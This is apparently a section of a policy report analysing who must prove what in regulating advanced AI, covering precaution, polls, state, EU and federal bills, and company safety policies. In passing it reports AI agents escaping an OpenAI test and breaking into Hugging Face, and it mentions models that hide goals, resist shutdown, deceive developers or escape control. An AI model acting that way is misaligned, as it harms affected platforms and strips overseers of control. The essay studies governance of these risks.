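Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, has argued that the strong precautionary principle defeats itself, because precautions carry risks too and a rule against taking risks would forbid them. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he still defended a narrower principle for catastrophes. Regulators should pay special attention to the worst outcomes even when they can't say how likely those are, and it can be reasonable to spend more than the expected loss to prevent them, as people do when they buy insurance. But he wanted regulators to consider the cost, look for the cheapest precaution that works, and check whether it creates catastrophic risks of its own.

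That last check is hard to apply to AI. Enforcing a worldwide ban could lead to war or permanent tyranny, and a world without superintelligence might be less able to stop an engineered pandemic. If the mere possibility of catastrophe were enough to forbid an action, regulators would have to forbid both the launch and the ban. To choose between them, they have to judge which catastrophe is more likely, so they still need some of the probabilities that the rule was supposed to replace.

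They may not need very precise ones, though. A regulator who thinks a pause has at most a 1% chance of leading to tyranny doesn't have to decide whether it would cut the risk from AI by five percentage points or by 15. Grace makes this kind of rough comparison when she calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" compared with those of underregulation, and adds that badly designed rules will often just slow AI down. She treats the comparison as obvious and gives no figures. It is plausible for safety tests or a pause with an expiry date, which would create little danger of tyranny, but much harder to accept for a permanent ban that governments enforce by watching every computer.

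## Settle who has to prove what

Even a rough comparison needs evidence, and people who argue about AI often disagree about who should provide it. Nobody can prove that AI will kill us or that it won't, so which side wins the argument depends on the burden of proof. A burden of proof has a supplier (who must provide the evidence), a standard (how strong it must be) and a default (what happens while the answer is uncertain).

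For a new drug, the manufacturer supplies the evidence, the standard is good results in clinical trials, and the default is that nobody may sell it. In a criminal trial, the prosecutor supplies the evidence, the standard is proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and the default is that the accused goes unpunished.

### Concede the danger, keep the default

Suppose an AI company that used to tell worried people to prove their case now accepts that AI might be dangerous and agrees to send the government a safety report on every new model. The company now supplies the evidence, but it can launch each model on the day it sends the report. The government can stop it only by showing that the report is wrong, so launching is still the default. If the government needs 18 months to do that and the company launches a model every six months, three more models will be in use by the time the government rules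 on the first. If the company needed approval first, it would have to convince the government with the same report before it could launch.

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 was partly a concession of this kind. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, describes it in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026). Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic, which would let outsiders supply evidence. But he asked for a limited slowdown, not a halt until the evaluators were satisfied.

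### How strong the evidence must be

A sensible standard depends on how bad each mistake would be. For a company that gains 100 by launching a safe system and loses 500 by launching a dangerous one, the break-even risk for launching now or never is

**100 ÷ (100 + 500), or about 17%.**

A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the system is at least 83% likely to be safe. By the same formula, anyone who insists on 99% is treating launching a dangerous system as 99 times as bad as losing a safe one. At Bostrom's break-even risk of 97%, evidence of a 3% chance of success would be enough. People who agree about the evidence may therefore still argue about the standard of proof because they disagree about the stakes.

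The formula is no help when nobody can put a number on the danger. The default then decides the outcome.

### What four public texts ask for

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on extinction, and in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released one on superintelligence. Mowshowitz reproduces both statements and some of the argument that followed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The table shows them alongside the comparison with surgery in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

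| Text | Supplier | Standard | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI companies and outside experts | "safe beyond a reasonable doubt" | No training of more powerful systems for at least six months |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None named | None | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | None named | "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control, plus public support | No superintelligence |
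| Surgery comparison, 2026 | Neither side in particular | Whichever gamble is better | None, because waiting is dangerous too |

The pause letter describes the burden of proof in the most detail. Its signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, with more confidence required for systems with larger possible effects. A footnote cites "ample legal precedent" for requiring systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, but the precedent it gives is an international principle that AI should not "pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much weaker standard. An ordinary car meets that standard, but nobody could call it safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

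The default in the letter covered only new systems. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that people could keep using systems already on the market. Signers didn't have to believe in the extinction scenarios, since the letter is also about propaganda and lost jobs. Marcus signed it, although he rejects them.

The extinction statement, by contrast, is the clearest case of people conceding the danger without changing the default. It calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and leaves everything else open. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei all signed it and went on building more powerful AI. They may have been wrong to do so, but nothing in the statement committed them to stopping.

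The superintelligence statement does set a default, a prohibition "not lifted before" its signatories' two conditions hold. Requiring public support means requiring consent, so even a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a press release by Hardin (2026), quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a ban until someone met the requirement, as the law already does with new drugs.

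How soon the ban would take effect depends on how superintelligence is defined. The text published with the statement describes AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The wording in the press release is "most" cognitive tasks, and a system could meet that definition several years earlier.

Bostrom denies that humanity has a "risk-free baseline" and objects to comparing AI with Russian roulette, which people can survive by not playing. He compares it instead with surgery for a patient who has severe heart disease and can expect to live only several more months without an operation. This makes waiting look far more dangerous than it is in his own model, which gives the average person another 40 years. In real surgery, the default is also not to operate, because a surgeon normally needs the patient's agreement first, and the surgeon can usually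 tell her how many earlier patients survived.

### Should developers have to show safety?

The case for making developers supply the evidence is that they have the systems, the staff to test them and the profits to pay for the tests. They also impose the danger on people who never agreed to it. Requiring those people to prove the danger would be like requiring drivers to prove that a bridge will fall down.

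The best objection is that developers might never be able to meet the standard, which would turn a temporary ban into a permanent one. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had advised the White House on AI, told critics that he would have stayed silent if the October 2025 statement had opposed superintelligence forever. He worried about a ban "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. If researchers need advanced systems to learn how to make them safe, a ban on those systems also stops them from producing the evidence needed to lift it. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the statement's two conditions.

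The comparison with drugs also makes the rule look much easier to satisfy than it would be for AI. A drug company can give a new medicine to a few hundred volunteers before millions take it, and an engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear. Nobody can try out an uncontrolled superintelligence on a few hundred people, and there is no accepted theory for calculating its behaviour.

Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, offers the most useful fix. He doesn't think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk to be very low, but not zero, since never building one would also have large downsides. Under that standard, developers don't need proof, but everyone needs to agree on a tolerable risk and a way to estimate it. He adds that many of the statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence in the next few years. If they are right, a sensibly enforced ban would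 hardly affect AI development in that time.

### Should those who want restrictions have to show harm?

A commenter at Human Progress, a project that documents improvements in living standards, quotes a line that states the opposite rule, that the burden of proof "belongs to those claiming that intelligence itself has become too dangerous to pursue". This rule protects people from having to justify everything they do to anyone who can imagine a disaster. History also gives it some support, because many alarms about new technology were false.

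*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) places the recent warnings about AI in that history. It defines a technopanic as "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. By that definition, a technopanic can be a response to a real danger, so applying the label to AI doesn't show that the warnings are wrong.

The history is also poor evidence about extinction. If a warning of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to record it, so every such warning on record is false, however great the danger was. The history is much better evidence about smaller disasters, because people survive to record them.

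Irving raises the more practical objection that clear evidence may come too late to use. This objection is strongest against a strict standard of proof. A weaker standard could still require regulators to supply evidence, such as test results showing that a model hides its goals or resists being switched off.

### Does a slower cure count as killing?

The burden of proof also depends on the dispute over whether a delay kills the people who die waiting for cures or only fails to save them. If a delay kills them, even someone who thinks restrictions generally need no special justification should demand one for the delay.

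In one online exchange, a supporter of regulation argued that a cancer patient could sue a factory that released the carcinogen, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure, or an agency that refused to fund the work. An opponent replied that her death mattered whether or not she could sue.

A ban relies on force, which makes it harder to justify than a refusal to fund research. But a company that launches a deadly AI also does something to people without their consent, and far more directly. A principle that puts a burden of proof on whoever causes harm therefore applies to developers too.

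The distinction also doesn't remove the need to count lives. Suppose that a death caused by AI is three times as bad as a death that AI could have prevented. On the simple count of lives, a year's delay then breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.25 percentage points instead of 0.75. This lowers the threshold substantially, but people who want a delay still have to argue that it would cut the risk by that much.

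### Can both sides start level?

Another approach gives neither side a special burden of proof. Each states its starting assumptions, and both revise them as evidence comes in. This fits Bostrom's view that every option is risky, and it prevents either side from winning just because the other can't prove its case.

But starting assumptions can matter more than the evidence. In the 2023 collaboration, the median sceptic put the chance of extinction or lasting collapse at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. Suppose both see evidence that is five times as likely if AI will cause such a catastrophe as if it won't. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, the sceptic should move to about 0.6% and the concerned participant to about 56%. If the break-even risk for a precaution is 10%, neither changes their mind about taking it. To reach 10%, the sceptic would need evidence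 more than 90 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

The greater weakness of this approach is that it has no default. Companies go on training models while the two sides compare assumptions, so in practice a neutral rule favours whatever is already happening. If a ban were already in force, it would favour the ban.

The supplier, the standard and the default can be chosen separately. There is a good case for making developers supply most of the evidence about their own systems, whatever the default, because nobody else can get it as easily. The standard can rise with the possible damage, as the pause letter proposed. The default can depend on whether people could reverse a mistake, which would favour releasing an ordinary chatbot and holding back a system that might escape control. Someone who gives great weight to the people dying now could accept this choice of supplier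 and standard and still reject a long wait.

### The Munk Debate

Evidence about how audiences respond to these arguments is thin. In a public debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (von Wendt, 2023) reports that 67% of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand and 33% disagreed, and that 92% said the debate could change their minds.

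The final count was 64% to 36%, after an early figure of 61% to 39%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, the organiser's page, records a swing of three points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. But the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked people to vote by email. Von Wendt couldn't find out how many did.

The swing could have appeared even if nobody changed their mind. If 50% of the motion's supporters and 57% of its opponents answered the email, the result would be 64% to 36%. Many people may also have switched in each direction and nearly cancelled each other out. Munk Debates (2023) is mistaken in noting that "only 3 percent" of the audience changed their opinions, because three points is the net change.

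According to von Wendt's summary, Tegmark argued that we can't simply assume superintelligence will be safe or impossible. One reader complained that Tegmark was reversing the burden of proof. The audience voted only on whether a threat exists, so the votes don't show which of them it agreed with.

### What the polls measure

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Of the respondents, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

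The public already held this view before the warnings from AI insiders that September. In February, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly". The Pew and AP-NORC polls aren't comparable enough to show that the September warnings had no effect. Pew counted 16% as "not sure", while the three main answers in the AP-NORC poll add up to 99%. Among people in the Pew poll who gave a definite opinion, 75% said "too quickly", so one could even argue from these figures that concern fell. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in May, but its wording was different again.

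People can also think AI is developing too fast without thinking it is likely to kill us. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same about protecting workers. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver who worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. He could want AI to slow down without having any view on superintelligence.

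Some polls come closer to measuring a trade-off. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters in which eight in ten favored careful development to manage the risks and two in ten favored rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. The result shows how people weigh caution against competition, but not how they would weigh it against a delayed cure for cancer. The same poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Any burden of proof needs someone to judge the evidence, and the public doesn't clearly favor anyone for that role.

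The Future of Life Institute asked most directly about proof of safety, in a poll it released with its October 2025 statement. Hardin reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A comment on plex's (2025) forum post about the statement, *Statement on Superintelligence*, gives the condition as "proven" safe. These standards differ, since scientists can agree that something is safe enough without having proved it. The result suggests that many Americans want developers to show safety first, but the institute is a campaign group that commissioned the poll to support its own proposal, and small changes of wording could change the result.

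Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone except the 5% who supported the current state of "unregulated development". That would include people who want some modest regulation, who might still be happy to see American companies race.

### Does admitting the danger frighten people?

Gardels claims in the title of his essay that conceding the danger makes the public more anxious. He published the essay on 14 September 2026, days after the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and just after Amodei called for a slowdown. Gardels points to these warnings and to AI agents that escaped from a test at OpenAI. He asks whether safeguards can now keep AI under control, and recalls Schmidt's advice to pull the plug if agents start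 communicating in ways that people can't understand.

These are understandable reasons for anxiety, but they don't show how anxious people are. The escape could have frightened people even if no one in the industry had admitted the danger. To isolate the effect of an admission, researchers could show Amodei's words to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves' answers.

Within about 48 hours of Coxon's warning, according to Fortune (2026), Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. This is good evidence that insiders' warnings got attention, but not that the wider public became more afraid. In results published before the September warnings, Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, which suggests that the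 public mood was already changing.

Even a perfect measurement of public anxiety wouldn't show who should bear the burden of proof, because people can overestimate or underestimate the danger. Public opinion matters more directly to whether a government has consent for the risks it allows. Under the October 2025 statement, a lack of public support would be enough to keep the ban in place, even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

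## Check whether laws and company rules moved the burden

No government has adopted the default in the October 2025 statement, which would keep superintelligence illegal until scientists and the public accepted it. But legislators and companies have written many other rules since 2023, and each determines who has to show what, how strong the evidence must be, and whether a model can stay on sale in the meantime. Most of these rules require developers to describe the danger, but far fewer require them to show that it is acceptably small.

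### Reporting a danger and arguing that it is acceptable

A duty to report requires a developer to disclose what it tested and what it found. A company could report that its new model gives useful advice on making a pathogen, that its filters block most such requests, and that it is releasing the model that day. If all of that is true, the company has met its duty, no matter how bad the findings are.

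A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts from a claim such as "nobody will be able to cause mass deaths with this model", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments that a developer of advanced AI could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it wouldn't try even if it could, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The company with the pathogen model can't use the first argument, so it would have to show that its filters withstand determined attackers, and blocking "most" requests might not be enough.

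Older industries have used safety cases for decades. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain made offshore operators submit a safety case, which the regulator had to accept before a platform could run. The regulator's power to refuse moves the burden of proof to the operator. Without that power, an AI developer can release a model even if the regulator finds its safety case unconvincing.

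### From reasonable assurance to publication

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier version required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. That August, after objections from AI companies, legislators changed the standard to "reasonable care".

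Assurance concerns the model, while care concerns the developer's conduct. A company could run every test a careful engineer could think of and still not know whether its model is safe. It couldn't give assurance, but it may well have taken reasonable care, which is the ordinary standard in negligence law. The final bill still forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But developers would have judged that risk themselves, without official approval, and in most cases the attorney general could have sought fines only once harm had occurred or was imminent.

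Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people would use them. He also wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, so he conceded the danger but rejected the bill's way of assigning the burden of proof.

A year later he signed SB 53, which an analysis for the California State Assembly calls "much narrower than its predecessor". Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 15 days according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

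The companies choose their own risk thresholds, so a developer that promises little has little to comply with. One that breaks its promises can be fined up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies the law counts as large. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading companies already followed. Formalizing them is still useful because a company that weakens its framework now has to publish its reasons.

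New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text, including the ban, with rules like California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In both California and New York, the legislature voted to limit what developers could release and the governor kept that limit from becoming law. Illinois added a requirement for independent audits, which the other two states lack. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes this requirement as the main distinguishing feature of the Illinois bill, SB 315.

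### What Europe asks for

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in American states and abroad, on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, companies whose new models pose "systemic risk" have had to test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The category includes, by default, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand further safeguards if it has a serious and substantiated concern, tell a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

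Druzin, Boute and Ramsden object in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the Act doesn't directly address the risk of human extinction. The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer, because it names loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Companies that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to send the Commission a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

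That is close to a safety case. But the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable and doesn't need the Commission's approval before release. A company can also refuse to sign, as Meta did, and comply with the Act in some other way.

Druzin and colleagues think governments already have a duty to do more. They argue that the precautionary principle, which the Rio Declaration applied to the environment, is a general principle of international law and covers AI too. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the principle requires. Even if courts accepted the argument, the principle would oblige governments to act but wouldn't settle what a developer has to show before a launch.

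### Two proposals for Congress

The main AI safety bill before the US Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require the largest developers to hire a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

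This would write a version of the expected-value comparison into law, along with its difficulties. The bill doesn't specify whether future generations count. Under Bostrom's assumptions about launching now or never, the break-even risk is 97%. A verifier who accepted those assumptions could in principle approve a superintelligence with a 90% chance of killing everyone, while one who counted all later generations might reject a risk far below 1%.

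The test also compares having a model with not having it, and leaves out the option of releasing it later. The invented company whose system had a 10% chance of being dangerous would pass, because its expected benefit of 90 exceeds its expected loss of 50. Yet waiting a year for a perfect test was worth about twice as much as launching immediately. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, a LessWrong post about the earlier draft, adds that audits of this kind tend to become box-ticking unless the standard sets minimum requirements.

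A model that fails the test could stay on sale. The verifier would report the failure and recommend corrections, and Commerce could write rules requiring some corrections, but the bill itself doesn't forbid the release. To stop a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which puts the burden back on the government. The bill defines this as a "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the deaths could come later.

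The Secretary could issue a first order based on a preliminary finding, and it would bind the developer once delivered. The developer could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence". The first order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge first. The company had been circulating the text in Congress when Politico published it on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage but would require Commerce to petition a federal court and show that the risk is foreseeable and imminent. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's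 control.

According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or independent evaluators. It would have to find a catastrophic risk before blocking a model, and would also have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

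Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could order a model offline the same day it learned that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and any dispute over the order would come afterwards. Anthropic's draft would allow the model to stay on sale until a judge agreed to stop it.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that courts should apply a meaningful standard because a government could abuse the power to halt a model, but that the standard shouldn't be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to the rules for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz replied that those are ordinary dangers, while losing control of AI could be permanent. He added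 that even in workplace cases, the government can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

Anthropic had asked for something broader in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the threshold was a significant risk of catastrophic harm. By October the risk had to be imminent. OpenAI's June blueprint also leaves release as the default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that under the blueprint, developers would have to submit models for a government test before release, but the evaluator couldn't block them, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline.

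### Blocked without a hearing

Cimino's worry about abuse has some basis. An executive order of 2 June 2026 said it didn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models, as the Center for American Progress notes. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI adds that people disagree about how serious the underlying vulnerability was.

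The government could therefore already block a model without first persuading a judge, and both proposals would narrow that power. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would stop other agencies from suspending models, although Cimino says it would leave export controls in place. Each proposal would require the government to prove more than it had to in June.

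Neither proposal has become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Sources quoted in Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) thought that only a separate Senate bill, from Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Both proposals would override much of two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Anthropic has promised to rewrite its draft's wording on state laws, but Cimino offered only to discuss the burden of proof further.

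### Sue after the harm

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). In an ordinary civil case, the state has to show that its account is more likely true than not, and the company can keep releasing models unless the court orders otherwise.

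The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company more careful, but only up to the amount it could lose. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of doing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $500 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $5 billion, a hundredth of the expected damage. After extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit. Lawsuits are much better suited to accidents like the break-in, which people survived and can learn from.

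The break-in also points to a gap in SB 53, which counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although developers must also report a model that deceives them in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, even if no one was hurt.

### What companies demand of themselves

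Some company rules put a heavier burden on the developer than American law does. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, including filters against help with biological weapons and tighter protection against theft of the model. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out the need for them, as it had with earlier models, even though it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

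OpenAI reasoned similarly that July, when it classified its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm, but it switched on the safeguards for that level.

In both cases uncertainty counted against the model, which reversed the burden of proof. But the companies released the models immediately, with extra safeguards. A filter that sometimes refuses a harmless biology question is a minor inconvenience compared with a year's delay, so these decisions don't show that the companies would hold a model back because of similar uncertainty.

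From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it removed the unilateral commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. It now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports. Time reported that the new policy promises a delay only if Anthropic leads the field and sees a significant risk of catastrophe. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has similarly let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

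Nine months after removing the commitment, Anthropic paused anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced the six-week training delay, which forecasters expect to hold back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. He also said Anthropic wouldn't release new frontier models for general use until its filters against misuse improved, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The default for those models is now no release, a larger change than any American law has made. But Anthropic alone judges whether the filters are good enough, and it can end the pause at any time.

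Outsiders may at least be able to check what Anthropic does. According to the announcement reproduced in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, the evaluators that Amodei promised in September will have permanent access to the company's systems, at the same level as employees. They are to verify that Anthropic follows its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. The announcement doesn't mention a power to stop a release.

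### Did the burden move?

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must show what | Standard | Can the model be on sale meanwhile? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text | Developer: that it guarded against critical harm | Reasonable care | Yes, unless the risk is unreasonable | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Developer: its risks, tests and safety plans | Honest disclosure and keeping to its own framework | Yes, once it publishes a report | In force |
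| RAISE Act, as amended | Developer: much the same as under SB 53 | Much the same as under SB 53 | Yes | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developer: that it has assessed and reduced systemic risks | "Acceptable" risk, for companies that sign the code | Yes, unless the Commission steps in | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer: adequate safeguards. To block a model, Commerce: imminent catastrophic risk | Benefits outweigh risks. For Commerce, "adequate evidence" | Yes, until Commerce issues an order | Pending in the House |
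| Anthropic's draft bill | Commerce: imminent catastrophic risk | Enough to persuade a court that owes it no deference | Yes, until the court issues an order | Not law, and Anthropic is revising it |
| California's suit against OpenAI | State: that poor safeguards led to harm | Usually, more likely than not | Yes, unless the court orders otherwise | Filed in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's 2025 safeguards | Anthropic: that the model doesn't need them | Clearly ruling out the danger | Yes, with the safeguards | Applied to Claude Opus 4 |
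| OpenAI's 2025 classification | OpenAI: that the model is below the "high" level | No definitive evidence of danger needed | Yes, with the safeguards | Applied to ChatGPT agent |
| Anthropic's policy since February 2026 | Anthropic: its risks and safety goals | Its own judgement | Yes, with no unilateral promise to pause | Current policy, alongside the November pause |
| Anthropic's November 2026 pause | Anthropic: that its misuse filters have improved | Its own judgement | No general release of new frontier models | In effect |

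One reading is that the burden has shifted to developers. In early 2023 an American company could train the most powerful model in the world without telling anyone what dangers it had found. SB 53 and the EU's rules now make developers put the risks in writing. Those records could help a court later decide whether a disaster was foreseeable. The EU code and the 2025 safeguard decisions support this reading best, because they make a developer reach a conclusion about the danger as well as list its tests.

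The other reading is that the burden has only changed form, because development continues unless someone other than the developer proves it is dangerous. Anthropic's draft, California's suit and the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers fit this reading. SB 53 does too, since a developer can publish an alarming report and release the model the same day.

The second reading better describes the law on release. Developers now have to supply much more of the evidence, but they rarely have to convince anyone before they launch. The clearest exception is Anthropic's own pause, which requires the company to convince only itself.

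Rules about release may also come too late for the most dangerous systems, which could escape control while their developers are still using them internally. SB 53 requires regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could halt development as well as sales. Commerce would have to learn of the danger in time to issue such an order. Mowshowitz warns that under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably be able to see inside a company only through an evaluator the company had picked.
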